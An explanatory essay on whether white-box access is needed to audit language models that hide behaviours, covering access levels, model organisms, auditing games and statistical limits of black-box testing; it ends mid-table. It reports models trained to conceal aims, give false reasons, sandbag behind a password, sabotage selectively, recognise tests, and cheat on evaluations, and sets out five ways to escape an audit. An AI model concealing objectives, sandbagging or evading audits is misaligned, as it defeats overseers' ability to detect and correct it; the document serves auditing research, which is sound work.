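# Whether white-box methods are needed to audit models that defeat black-box auditing

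## Audits, access to a model, and test models with hidden behaviour

An alignment audit is a systematic search of an AI model for objectives or habits that its developer did not intend and that ordinary testing may miss. The models here are large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. The auditor can be a member of the developer's staff, an outside organization, or another AI model using tools.

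*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) explains why ordinary testing may not be enough. Most safety tests check whether a model ever appears to behave badly, but a model that can work out how its testers will grade it can pass for the wrong reasons. A developer would want to know this before release, while it can still retrain the model or hold it back. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. One problem it found was a tendency to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic also listed an alignment assessment among the safety evaluations of the later Claude Opus 4.6.

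### What is inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. A mid-sized model such as Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has about 70 billion of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the layers compute while processing a text, so they change with every input.

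A gradient measures how much a quantity, such as the model's error on an example, would change if each weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to alter a prompt to make a particular output more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

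### Levels of access

Auditors' access varies widely. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) borrowed the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and added outside-the-box access, which concerns the model's history and use.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to write inputs, send them and analyse the outputs | Writing prompts by hand to draw out a harmful reply |
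| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Searching for a harmful prompt, with the probabilities showing which attempts come close |
| White-box | The whole system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Computing a prompt from gradients, or reading the activations |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment: code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Searching the training data for the source of an odd behaviour |

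Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a higher level of it. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without knowing anything about its training data, or have the data without being able to run the model.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, a form of grey-box access that is nearly white-box. The auditor can run any procedure on the model, but only through the developer's servers, and cannot copy the weights. This addresses developers' main objection, that the weights may leak. Another way to address it is to have auditors work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

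Researchers disagree about whether black-box access, the lowest level, is enough for an audit. Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for a rigorous one, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. In the comparison that follows, a black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and a white-box method reads or changes the model's weights, activations or gradients.

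### Techniques near the boundary

Some techniques look more invasive than they are. A user sees a chat as an exchange of messages, but the model receives a single text with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Anthropic's documentation for its older text-completion interface shows this format. The model only continues the text, so an auditor who controls all of it can do more than ask questions.

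One such technique is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In an Anthropic exercise, auditors began the reply with what looked like private notes on what not to mention. The model sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid the subject its trainers had taught it to conceal. An auditor can also end the text with the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model writes what a user would say next. Training a model to keep a secret usually covers only its replies as the assistant, so the model can reveal the secret when it writes as someone else.

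*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test models for auditing research, classes both techniques as black-box. That seems right, since the input and output are only text. But an outside auditor may not be able to use them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented prefilling as an ordinary feature for customers, but Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 rejects requests that contain a prefilled reply. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and prefill whatever they like. So when a black-box technique does well in an experiment, the auditor may have had more control over the model than a paying customer has.

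Fine-tuning is harder to classify. An auditor might fine-tune a model to look for dormant abilities, because a few examples can restore harmful skills that the developer's safety training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as possible only with white-box or de facto white-box access. Their example of de facto white-box access is a service through which OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. The customer uploads example texts and queries the altered model, but never sees its weights or activations. Fine-tuning is still a white-box method by the definition above because it changes the weights, even though the auditor handles only text.

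The case matters because it separates access to weights from interpretability, which people often conflate. Interpretability is the attempt to translate a model's internal computations into terms a person can understand. Neither fine-tuning nor a gradient-guided search for prompts requires this translation. If fine-tuning exposed a behaviour that no prompt could bring out, that would be good evidence that auditors should have access to the weights (or to a service that alters them on request), but it would not be evidence that anyone can usefully read activations.

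### Model organisms and auditing games

To find out which auditing methods work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, they cannot tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the method missed it. This problem is worst for deception, because a model that deceives well also escapes detection. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic proposed deliberately building deceptive models and testing whether the available methods catch them.

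A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it. The name comes from biology, and a speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* likened the work to studying a disease in mice. The planted behaviour, which the auditor does not know, is called the hidden behaviour, and it need not be dangerous. For example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, to favour Italian food, and to believe false facts about baking cakes.

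The hidden behaviours in test models, known as model organisms, stand in for faults that arise on their own in ordinary training, and the value of the tests depends on how closely they resemble those faults. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that researchers usually simply assume model organisms are similar enough to deployed models for the findings to carry over.

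In an auditing game, auditors try to find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. Anthropic ran one with a Claude model that had been trained to exploit errors in reward models. Developers commonly use a reward model to train a chatbot by scoring its replies in imitation of human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the Claude model that reward models really make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it never to admit this.

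Four teams then investigated the model, and three gave the right explanation. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The other three all found the small set of training documents that described the reward models' errors, which made the rest fairly easy. Outside-the-box access therefore seems to have decided the result. However, Anthropic warned against reading much into the ranking of four teams, and the training data may contain no such documents about a real fault.

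Auditing games with human players are expensive, and nobody can play the same one twice. Researchers have therefore turned to investigator agents, which are language models that carry out an audit with a given set of tools. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, reports that such agents helped test Claude Opus 4 before its release.

Sheshadri and colleagues built their auditing agent on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent can always chat with the target model, and each configuration adds one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must offer ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every pairing of target and tool. The uplift is how much more often the agent succeeds with the tool than without it. Allowing ten guesses is lenient, because a developer with ten suspicions about its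 model, one of them correct, would still have to find out which.

### Planting a behaviour

Researchers usually plant a behaviour in one of two ways. The first, transcript distillation, trains the model on example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. For each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a Claude model to show the behaviour and collected 3,000 conversations. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would behave normally the rest of the time.

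The second way, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the target on documents that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each behaviour. These documents discuss fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in an invented model named PRISM-4. During an audit, the target's standing instructions state that it is PRISM-4 but don't mention the behaviour. The target then behaves as the documents described.

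Other experiments also suggest that description alone can work. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to game its training signal could strengthen or weaken that tendency, even though none of the documents contained examples of it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, concluded that training on documents often, but not always, gives a model beliefs that pass as genuine.

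Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their March 2026 summary that models trained on documents confessed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. Either rate would make an audit too easy, so the researchers added a second round of training against confession. They used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten replies in one of two ways. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models. The stronger suppression method reduced the confession rate to about 2% for models trained on documents and about 1% for those trained on conversations.

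The two kinds of suppression differ in their training objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Three objectives recur in this research. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a response, and *p*₀ the probability that a copy of the model frozen before this training gives to the same response. Let *r* = log(*p*/*p*₀).

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises *p* for the example responses, so that the model learns to imitate them.
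- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), takes pairs of responses and raises *r* for the preferred one relative to *r* for the rejected one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from *KTO* (2024), takes single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and pushes *r* above a baseline for the desirable ones and below it for the undesirable ones.

In AuditBench, the SFT data for training models not to confess contained only the cleaned-up replies. The KTO data also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which probably explains why KTO worked better. AuditBench planted the behaviours in two ways, both using SFT but on different data. Szablewski and colleagues also planted behaviours with DPO. A training recipe consists of the objective, the data and the procedure, and two models with the same hidden behaviour can come from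 quite different recipes.

Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour, and a capable auditor has tried every text-only method without finding it. Would a method that reads or changes the model's weights, activations or gradients have found it? If experiments on model organisms suggest that it would, how many models, training recipes and seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) must they cover before anyone should expect the method to work on a model whose hidden behaviour nobody planted?

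## What questioning a model can and cannot show

In the simplest black-box audit, the auditor sends a model many prompts and checks the replies. Suppose a behaviour appears on a share ε of all inputs, and the auditor draws *m* prompts independently at random from those inputs. Each prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − ε, so all *m* miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and the auditor sends 10,000 prompts, the probability that all of them miss is about 90.5%, so the auditor has a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 prompts.

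Surgeons use the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate how common a complication could still be after *n* operations without one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when *n* is above 30. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no complications in *n* operations would be less than about 5%. So an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 prompts still cannot exclude a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would produce 30,000 failures over 100 million uses.

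The rule assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour on sight and that the prompts come from the same population as real use. Recognising the behaviour is difficult when nobody has told the auditor what it is. A model trained to favour Italian food could recommend lasagne fifty times before an auditor suspected a bias.

### Tests and real use

Safety tests usually look different from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

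Their remedy is to replay conversations that users had with an earlier model. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds. Across 60 forecasts covering three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

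The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment. A test that uses real users' prompts can therefore still mispredict a model's behavior if its environment differs from the real one.

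Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new misbehaviour could be and still show up in their audit. With about 700,000 replies, the rule of three would give a limit of roughly 1 in 233,000. They set the limit at 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that the audit would notice a new problem only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. The more cautious limit seems right for an auditor who does not know what to look for, but it leaves rarer failures uncovered. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

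An outside auditor can do a weaker version of this. When the researchers replaced their private records with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. All of these gains came from records of how people use the model, which count as outside-the-box access, and none required reading the model's weights or activations.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

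Plain sampling records each reply only as a yes or a no, which discards information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each prompt was to produce the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that a model nearly always refuses still have a small probability *p* of working. They converted each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger deployment. For misuse, forecasts made from 900 prompts for a set of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

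The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments used the model's token probabilities, which requires grey-box access. Repeated sampling can replace these probabilities, but it takes many more queries.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's replies alone. The method sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, makes variations on them and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the probability of replies as extreme as the last ones kept. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach replies with a probability of one in a thousand. The method estimated the probability of very long replies with as few as 200 queries, and the models tested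 included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts are strings of tokens that a program generates from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Both methods work because real failures come in degrees. A reply can be somewhat too long, and a refusal can fail once in a thousand tries. If a behaviour is absent until some condition triggers it, the auditor has no trend to extrapolate and no extreme reply to build on. Both methods also need someone to define the behaviour first, which is what the auditor has to find in an auditing game.

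### A condition rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses the all-or-nothing case mathematically. The model behaves differently on inputs that meet some condition, which make up a share ε of test inputs and a much larger share δ of inputs in real use. Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how bad it is, and *L* is the difference in average loss between inputs that meet the condition and those that do not. The evaluator wants to estimate the average loss in real use but can sample only from the test inputs.

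Imagine that a coin toss decides whether the evaluator gets a safe model or an unsafe one. The two give identical replies unless the condition holds, and in real use their average losses differ by δ*L*. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the *m* test prompts meets the condition, so the replies contain no clue as to which model it is. Whatever the evaluator then estimates, it will be on the wrong side of the midpoint at least half the time, and each such mistake costs at least δ*L*/2. The expected error is therefore at least

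(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

When *m*ε is at most 1/6, this is at least (5/24)δ*L*, or about 0.21δ*L*. For the earlier audit of 10,000 prompts with ε at 1 in 100,000, suppose the condition holds in half of real uses and the unsafe model always fails when it does. The true failure rate is then either zero or 50%. The bound is about 0.11, so no way of analysing the replies gets the average error below about 11 percentage points. The probability of missing the condition still comes from the sampling formula. The bound adds the size of the resulting error, which depends on how common the condition is in use.

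A real auditor can be adaptive, choosing each question in light of the earlier answers and asking about things that the standard tests leave out. For this case, Srivastava considers conditions so arbitrary that earlier answers don't help the auditor choose the next question. Each query then has a probability ε of meeting the condition whatever the strategy, and the bound becomes (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

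Replacing δ with ε lowers the bound in the same example from 0.11 to about 0.000002. A condition scattered this arbitrarily is, on average, as rare in real use as in the audit, so missing it matters much less. The adaptive result therefore does not show that a clever auditor will miss something that is common in real use.

These constants come from the text of the paper's first version, from February 2026. Its online abstract gives a far stronger adaptive bound of δ*L*/16, but Srivastava does not prove that bound in the text, and a remark there explains why the construction cannot produce it. Cryptographic proofs go further and show that, under standard but unproven assumptions, there are planted triggers that no efficient auditor can find through queries alone.

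#### What white-box access adds in the proof

In the white-box part of the paper, the evaluator has a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internals to predict whether an input meets the condition. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of condition-meeting inputs it classifies correctly, plus the same share for condition-free inputs, minus 1. According to the theorem, (18/(γ²*e*²)) ln(12/η) samples from real use and as many from tests are enough to estimate the loss in real use to within *e*, with at most a probability η of a larger error. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, estimating the loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples from each source.

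But the comparison did not allow the black-box evaluator any samples from real use. With them, it could average the losses of the replies and, by the same inequality the theorem uses, would need about 740 samples for the same accuracy. So the advantage in the proof comes from the samples, and the comparison can't isolate any contribution from the probe.

The proof of the theorem also drops a factor in its last step (the share of uses in which the condition holds), so the formulas that correct for the probe's mistakes do not give the right losses on average. Suppose this share is 10%, the probe is right 90% of the time, and the model fails exactly when the condition holds. As samples are added, the estimated failure rate then converges to about 1.2% instead of the correct 10%.

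Srivastava says the worst-case models would also defeat two known white-box defences, one that looks for clusters in the activations and one that looks for unusual structure in the weights.

#### How far real models fit the assumptions

The proof requires that the model give no sign of the behaviour unless the condition holds. Real models do leak such signs. Jones and colleagues found small non-zero probabilities where a model that fully met this requirement would give zeros. Even after the stronger training against confession, the AuditBench models confessed on about 1–2% of test prompts. At those rates, an auditor who sends 150 to 300 similar prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one confession, though it helps only if the auditor believes it. Srivastava's extension for "partial leakage" still assumes identical replies wherever the condition does not hold.

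The assumption that the evaluator knows nothing about real use is also too strong, at least for a developer with logs of earlier conversations. It fits an outside auditor better, and it fits any evaluator when people use a new model in ways they never used the old one.

Srivastava gives toxic language and, for a self-driving car, snow as examples of conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. An auditor who thinks of snow can test in snow. It is harder to test for a condition that no one has thought of, or one that tests exclude by their nature. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* points out that alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably tell them from deployment.

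Srivastava concedes that the bounds describe deliberately constructed worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models work this way. The bounds show that a black-box audit that finds no problems cannot by itself rule out such a model. How likely training is to produce one is an empirical question.

### Certifying a rate and certifying a rule

A claim about a model can concern its average behavior, such as "the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests", or every input, such as "the model never reveals a password". In their ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that black-box tests work very differently for these two kinds of claim.

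An auditor can certify a model's average behavior from random samples, however strange the model is inside. Certifying averages for many kinds of use at once takes more tests. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of kinds when they have nothing in common, but much more slowly when they overlap.

Wu and colleagues study rules that take a string of *n* bits and output 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. They ask how many queries it takes to estimate the number of failing inputs to within *M*. No evaluator that makes *T* queries can do this reliably for every rule that a modestly sized circuit can compute if *T*(2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻², even if it uses earlier answers to choose later queries.

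The proof compares a function that never fails with one that fails on 2*M* + 1 inputs in an unknown place. With probability at least 3/4, none of the queries lands on a failing input. The evaluator must then give the same answer in both cases, and any answer is off by more than *M* in one of them. The evaluator's answer is therefore off by more than *M* at least 3/8 of the time.

With *n* = 40, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and *M* = 100, even 1.3 billion queries cannot reliably distinguish a function with no failures from one with 201. If those queries were random and found no failures, the rule of three would put the number of failing inputs below about 2,500 with 95% confidence. That is an excellent result for most purposes, but it is worthless if a single failure would be catastrophic and somebody knows how to trigger it.

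Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but prove them only for circuits. They also give an encouraging exception, the parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss a wrong one only about once in a million tries. A modest black-box audit could find a trained model's faults if they were spread across many inputs in this way, but not if they were confined to a few isolated inputs. The theorem does not establish which is true of language models.

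*The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point without mathematics. It describes two hypothetical models. One looks more capable than it is because it merely looks up stored answers to the test questions. The other looks safer than it is because it routes test questions to a harmless component and everything else to a dangerous one. The essay acknowledges that neither is realistic, but people dismiss them because of a belief about how models work inside, and that belief does not come from the test results alone.

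According to *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at ICML in 2026, black-box tests cannot guarantee that a model will stay aligned after a later update, even with unlimited queries. Two models can give the same reply to every prompt and still respond differently to the same further training, because different weights can produce the same replies. An auditor could check a planned update by applying it to a copy of the model and testing the result. This requires fine-tuning access but no interpretability.

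### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues base their case against black-box audits on five premises. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms for businesses and regulators, answered each in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She calls all five wrong, but she accepts three as facts and denies only that they matter to an auditor.

One of the three is that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately, such as the model and its filters. O'Neil replies that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that someone else should find out where. That works if people will only ever use the whole system, but less well if the same model will later run behind different filters. Even then, the auditor could ask the developer for text-only access to the unfiltered model, which would still be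 black-box.

Casper and colleagues also say that black-box explanations are unreliable. Auditors who alter the input and watch the output often misidentify the cause of a decision, and a language model's account of its own reasoning is often unfaithful. O'Neil agrees, and adds that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. That is sensible advice for a lending algorithm, but in an alignment audit the aim behind a behaviour can be what the auditor is looking for. In Anthropic's auditing game, a list of the model's odd habits would not have revealed its general aim of pleasing reward models.

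Finally, she concedes that black-box results offer little help with repairs. A developer can train the model on the examples it failed, but this may leave the underlying fault in place. O'Neil sees a conflict of interest when auditors are also paid to fix the problems they find. She seems right that how little black-box results help with repairs has no bearing on whether an audit can detect a problem.

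Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they rely on rules of thumb about which ones are relevant, and these have missed jailbreaks and planted triggers. O'Neil says that she uses no rules of thumb. She collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. This answers the objection well for a system that has been making decisions for years, and replaying old conversations extends the method to a new chatbot. But the data are outside-the-box access, so her practice is not a defence of auditors who can only send queries. Historical data also cannot include situations that have not come up yet. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the ability to try such situations in advance as an advantage of black-box access, though the auditor must first think of them.

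The remaining premise is that black-box results can mislead. The auditor's choice of questions biases them, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. A system might also pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. O'Neil replies that an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. She is right if the system is just as consistent in real use, since a bias that never affects a decision harms nobody. But if it is consistent only on the tests, a safe model and Srivastava's unsafe one would both pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. This is fair for the inputs the auditor tried, provided the model treats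 them the same way when a user sends them.

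## What counts as defeating a black-box audit

A model defeats a black-box audit if an auditor using certain text-only methods, on a certain budget, cannot tell it from a model without the hidden behaviour. A behaviour too rare to appear in 10,000 prompts may appear in 300,000, and a model that never confesses when asked directly may confess under prefilling. Two auditors with the same access and time may also think of different questions. Anyone who claims that a model "defeats black-box auditing" should therefore report who audited it, what methods they used, and how long they spent.

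The comparison with an innocent model is needed so that false alarms count against the auditor. Without it, an auditor could catch every guilty model simply by accusing every model.

The result also depends on whether the audit is supposed to find a model's odd habits or the aim behind them.

### Five ways to escape an audit

A model that denies a behaviour when asked hides little if the auditor can see the behaviour anyway. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports an example that nobody planted. Every model it checked for cheating on its tests tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it. The institute found the cheating by monitoring what the models did. The AuditBench models also rarely confess, yet auditors often catch them.

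Other models show a behaviour only in rare contexts but do nothing to conceal it there. In January 2026 Anthropic described three models that it had trained to delete data, break code or give unhelpful answers when Anthropic staff used them, but generally not otherwise. It had not trained them to hide the sabotage or to evade an audit. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and cleared two benign models. An audit limited to ordinary customers' questions would probably have missed the sabotage.

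A model can also admit what it did and give a false reason. Anthropic reports that the Claude model it trained to please reward models once put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. The model had not hidden the behaviour, since the chocolate was listed in the recipe, but an auditor who believed the answer would have missed the objective.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. A sandbagging model doesn't need to lie about its conduct, because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a model called Cedar to answer many kinds of test question as a much smaller model would, unless the prompt contained a password. This behaviour was hard to detect even though it was Cedar's default.

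Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and it may say so in its output. Willison (2025) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report its developer published about the model. Anthropic had put the model in scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Sending more prompts can help to find behaviour that appears only in rare contexts, but if a behaviour appears only when the model does not recognise a test, more prompts will not bring it out unless some of them pass for real use.

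One model can combine several of these. A sandbagger might underperform on a single type of task, deny it, and perform normally whenever it suspects the auditor is looking for sandbagging.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In Anthropic's auditing game, the model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behavior to errors that its training data attributed to reward models, and to list more than 90% of those errors. The decisive step was discovering that the model had learned about these errors, because a team could then get the list by searching the training data or asking the model.

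| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Text interface only | No discovery | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many "features", which a person tries to interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. In a 90-minute search, Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, and looked at which features became active. One was also active on training documents about the errors of reward models.

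That time makes the method look somewhat faster than it is. Anthropic had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but one member, in New York, found the documents before most of the team in California had woken up. The organisers then split the team in two. Team 1 was this auditor and anyone who had seen the solution, and Team 2 was everyone else. Because Team 1 was made a separate team only after this auditor had succeeded, an estimate of the method's speed should also include Team 2's 31 hours.

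Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course, for example to add a film recommendation, and then examined similar features. One led to training examples that still contained the model's private notes, which the organisers had forgotten to delete from 44 of about 70,000 examples. The team prefilled replies with the label that marked these notes, which exposed more quirks. It then combined the quirks in one prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was the one about reward models.

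Team 3 had the weights but used the model only through text. It sampled hundreds of replies that began with made-up private notes, and noticed repeated mentions of reward models and of an Oxford study. Before searching the training data for these terms, it happened to search for the names of two invented people in a training example, including "Carlos Mendoza". The search turned up an incriminating document about a different Carlos Mendoza, because the models that wrote the data kept reusing the same few names. Anthropic regards this as an accident of the set-up. It believes the planned search would have found the documents immediately anyway, which seems right.

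Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. It came close at times. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the model gave itself 8.5 on average. But the team could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk into the model directly. With access to the training data, it could have ruled this out, because the data contained no examples of some of the quirks.

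However, the model did not defeat every possible black-box audit. When Anthropic asked it directly about the Oxford study on reward models, it described the study and listed all 52 errors. Team 3 had come across the study's name through text alone, so an auditor without access to the weights or the data could in principle have completed the audit by asking one more question, though Team 4 did not think of that question in more than 70 hours.

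#### How much credit interpretability deserves

Every team with the weights also had the training data. Nobody tried either one alone, so we can't tell from the game how much each contributed. The winning teams all found their answer in the same documents, about one in 10,000 of the texts in the largest set of training data. Auditors also rely on data to interpret a feature, since they do so by reading the texts that activate it.

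Anthropic later tested whether semantic search, a simpler tool that ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query, would have found the same incriminating documents. With Team 1's sentence as the query, it found them just as well without using the audited model. Team 1's method may therefore have worked mostly by searching the model's training data rather than by reading its secret knowledge.

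When the researchers tried a different query, an omelette recipe into which the model had slipped chocolate, semantic search returned other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe, however, included some about the errors of reward models. Anthropic switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is better evidence for sparse autoencoders than Team 1's success, because a text search could not have produced these findings. But the people who ran this test already knew the answer, and a blind auditor might not have picked out the right features from those about cooking.

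#### The same game with investigator agents

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with an investigator agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

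The same model therefore defeats a single run of this auditor 87% of the time and the combined version 58% of the time. If the runs were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify which runs had succeeded.

Anthropic says interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. That fits the human game, but access to training data is still part of the explanation. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to a new model. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors.

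In one successful run, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing. The idea came from a white-box method, but the example doesn't rule out that a long enough conversation would have produced it too. A separate agent that relies on hundreds of parallel conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

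### Models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues, at UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an auditing game that also included innocent models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be innocent, but not with the other four.

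In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the models' activations. In the second it had 80 more and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the blue team's estimated probability that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger: imitated Llama 3.1 8B on many tests | 25% | 96% |
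| Oak | Sandbagger: underperformed only on hacking puzzles; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent: overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent: sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent: Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

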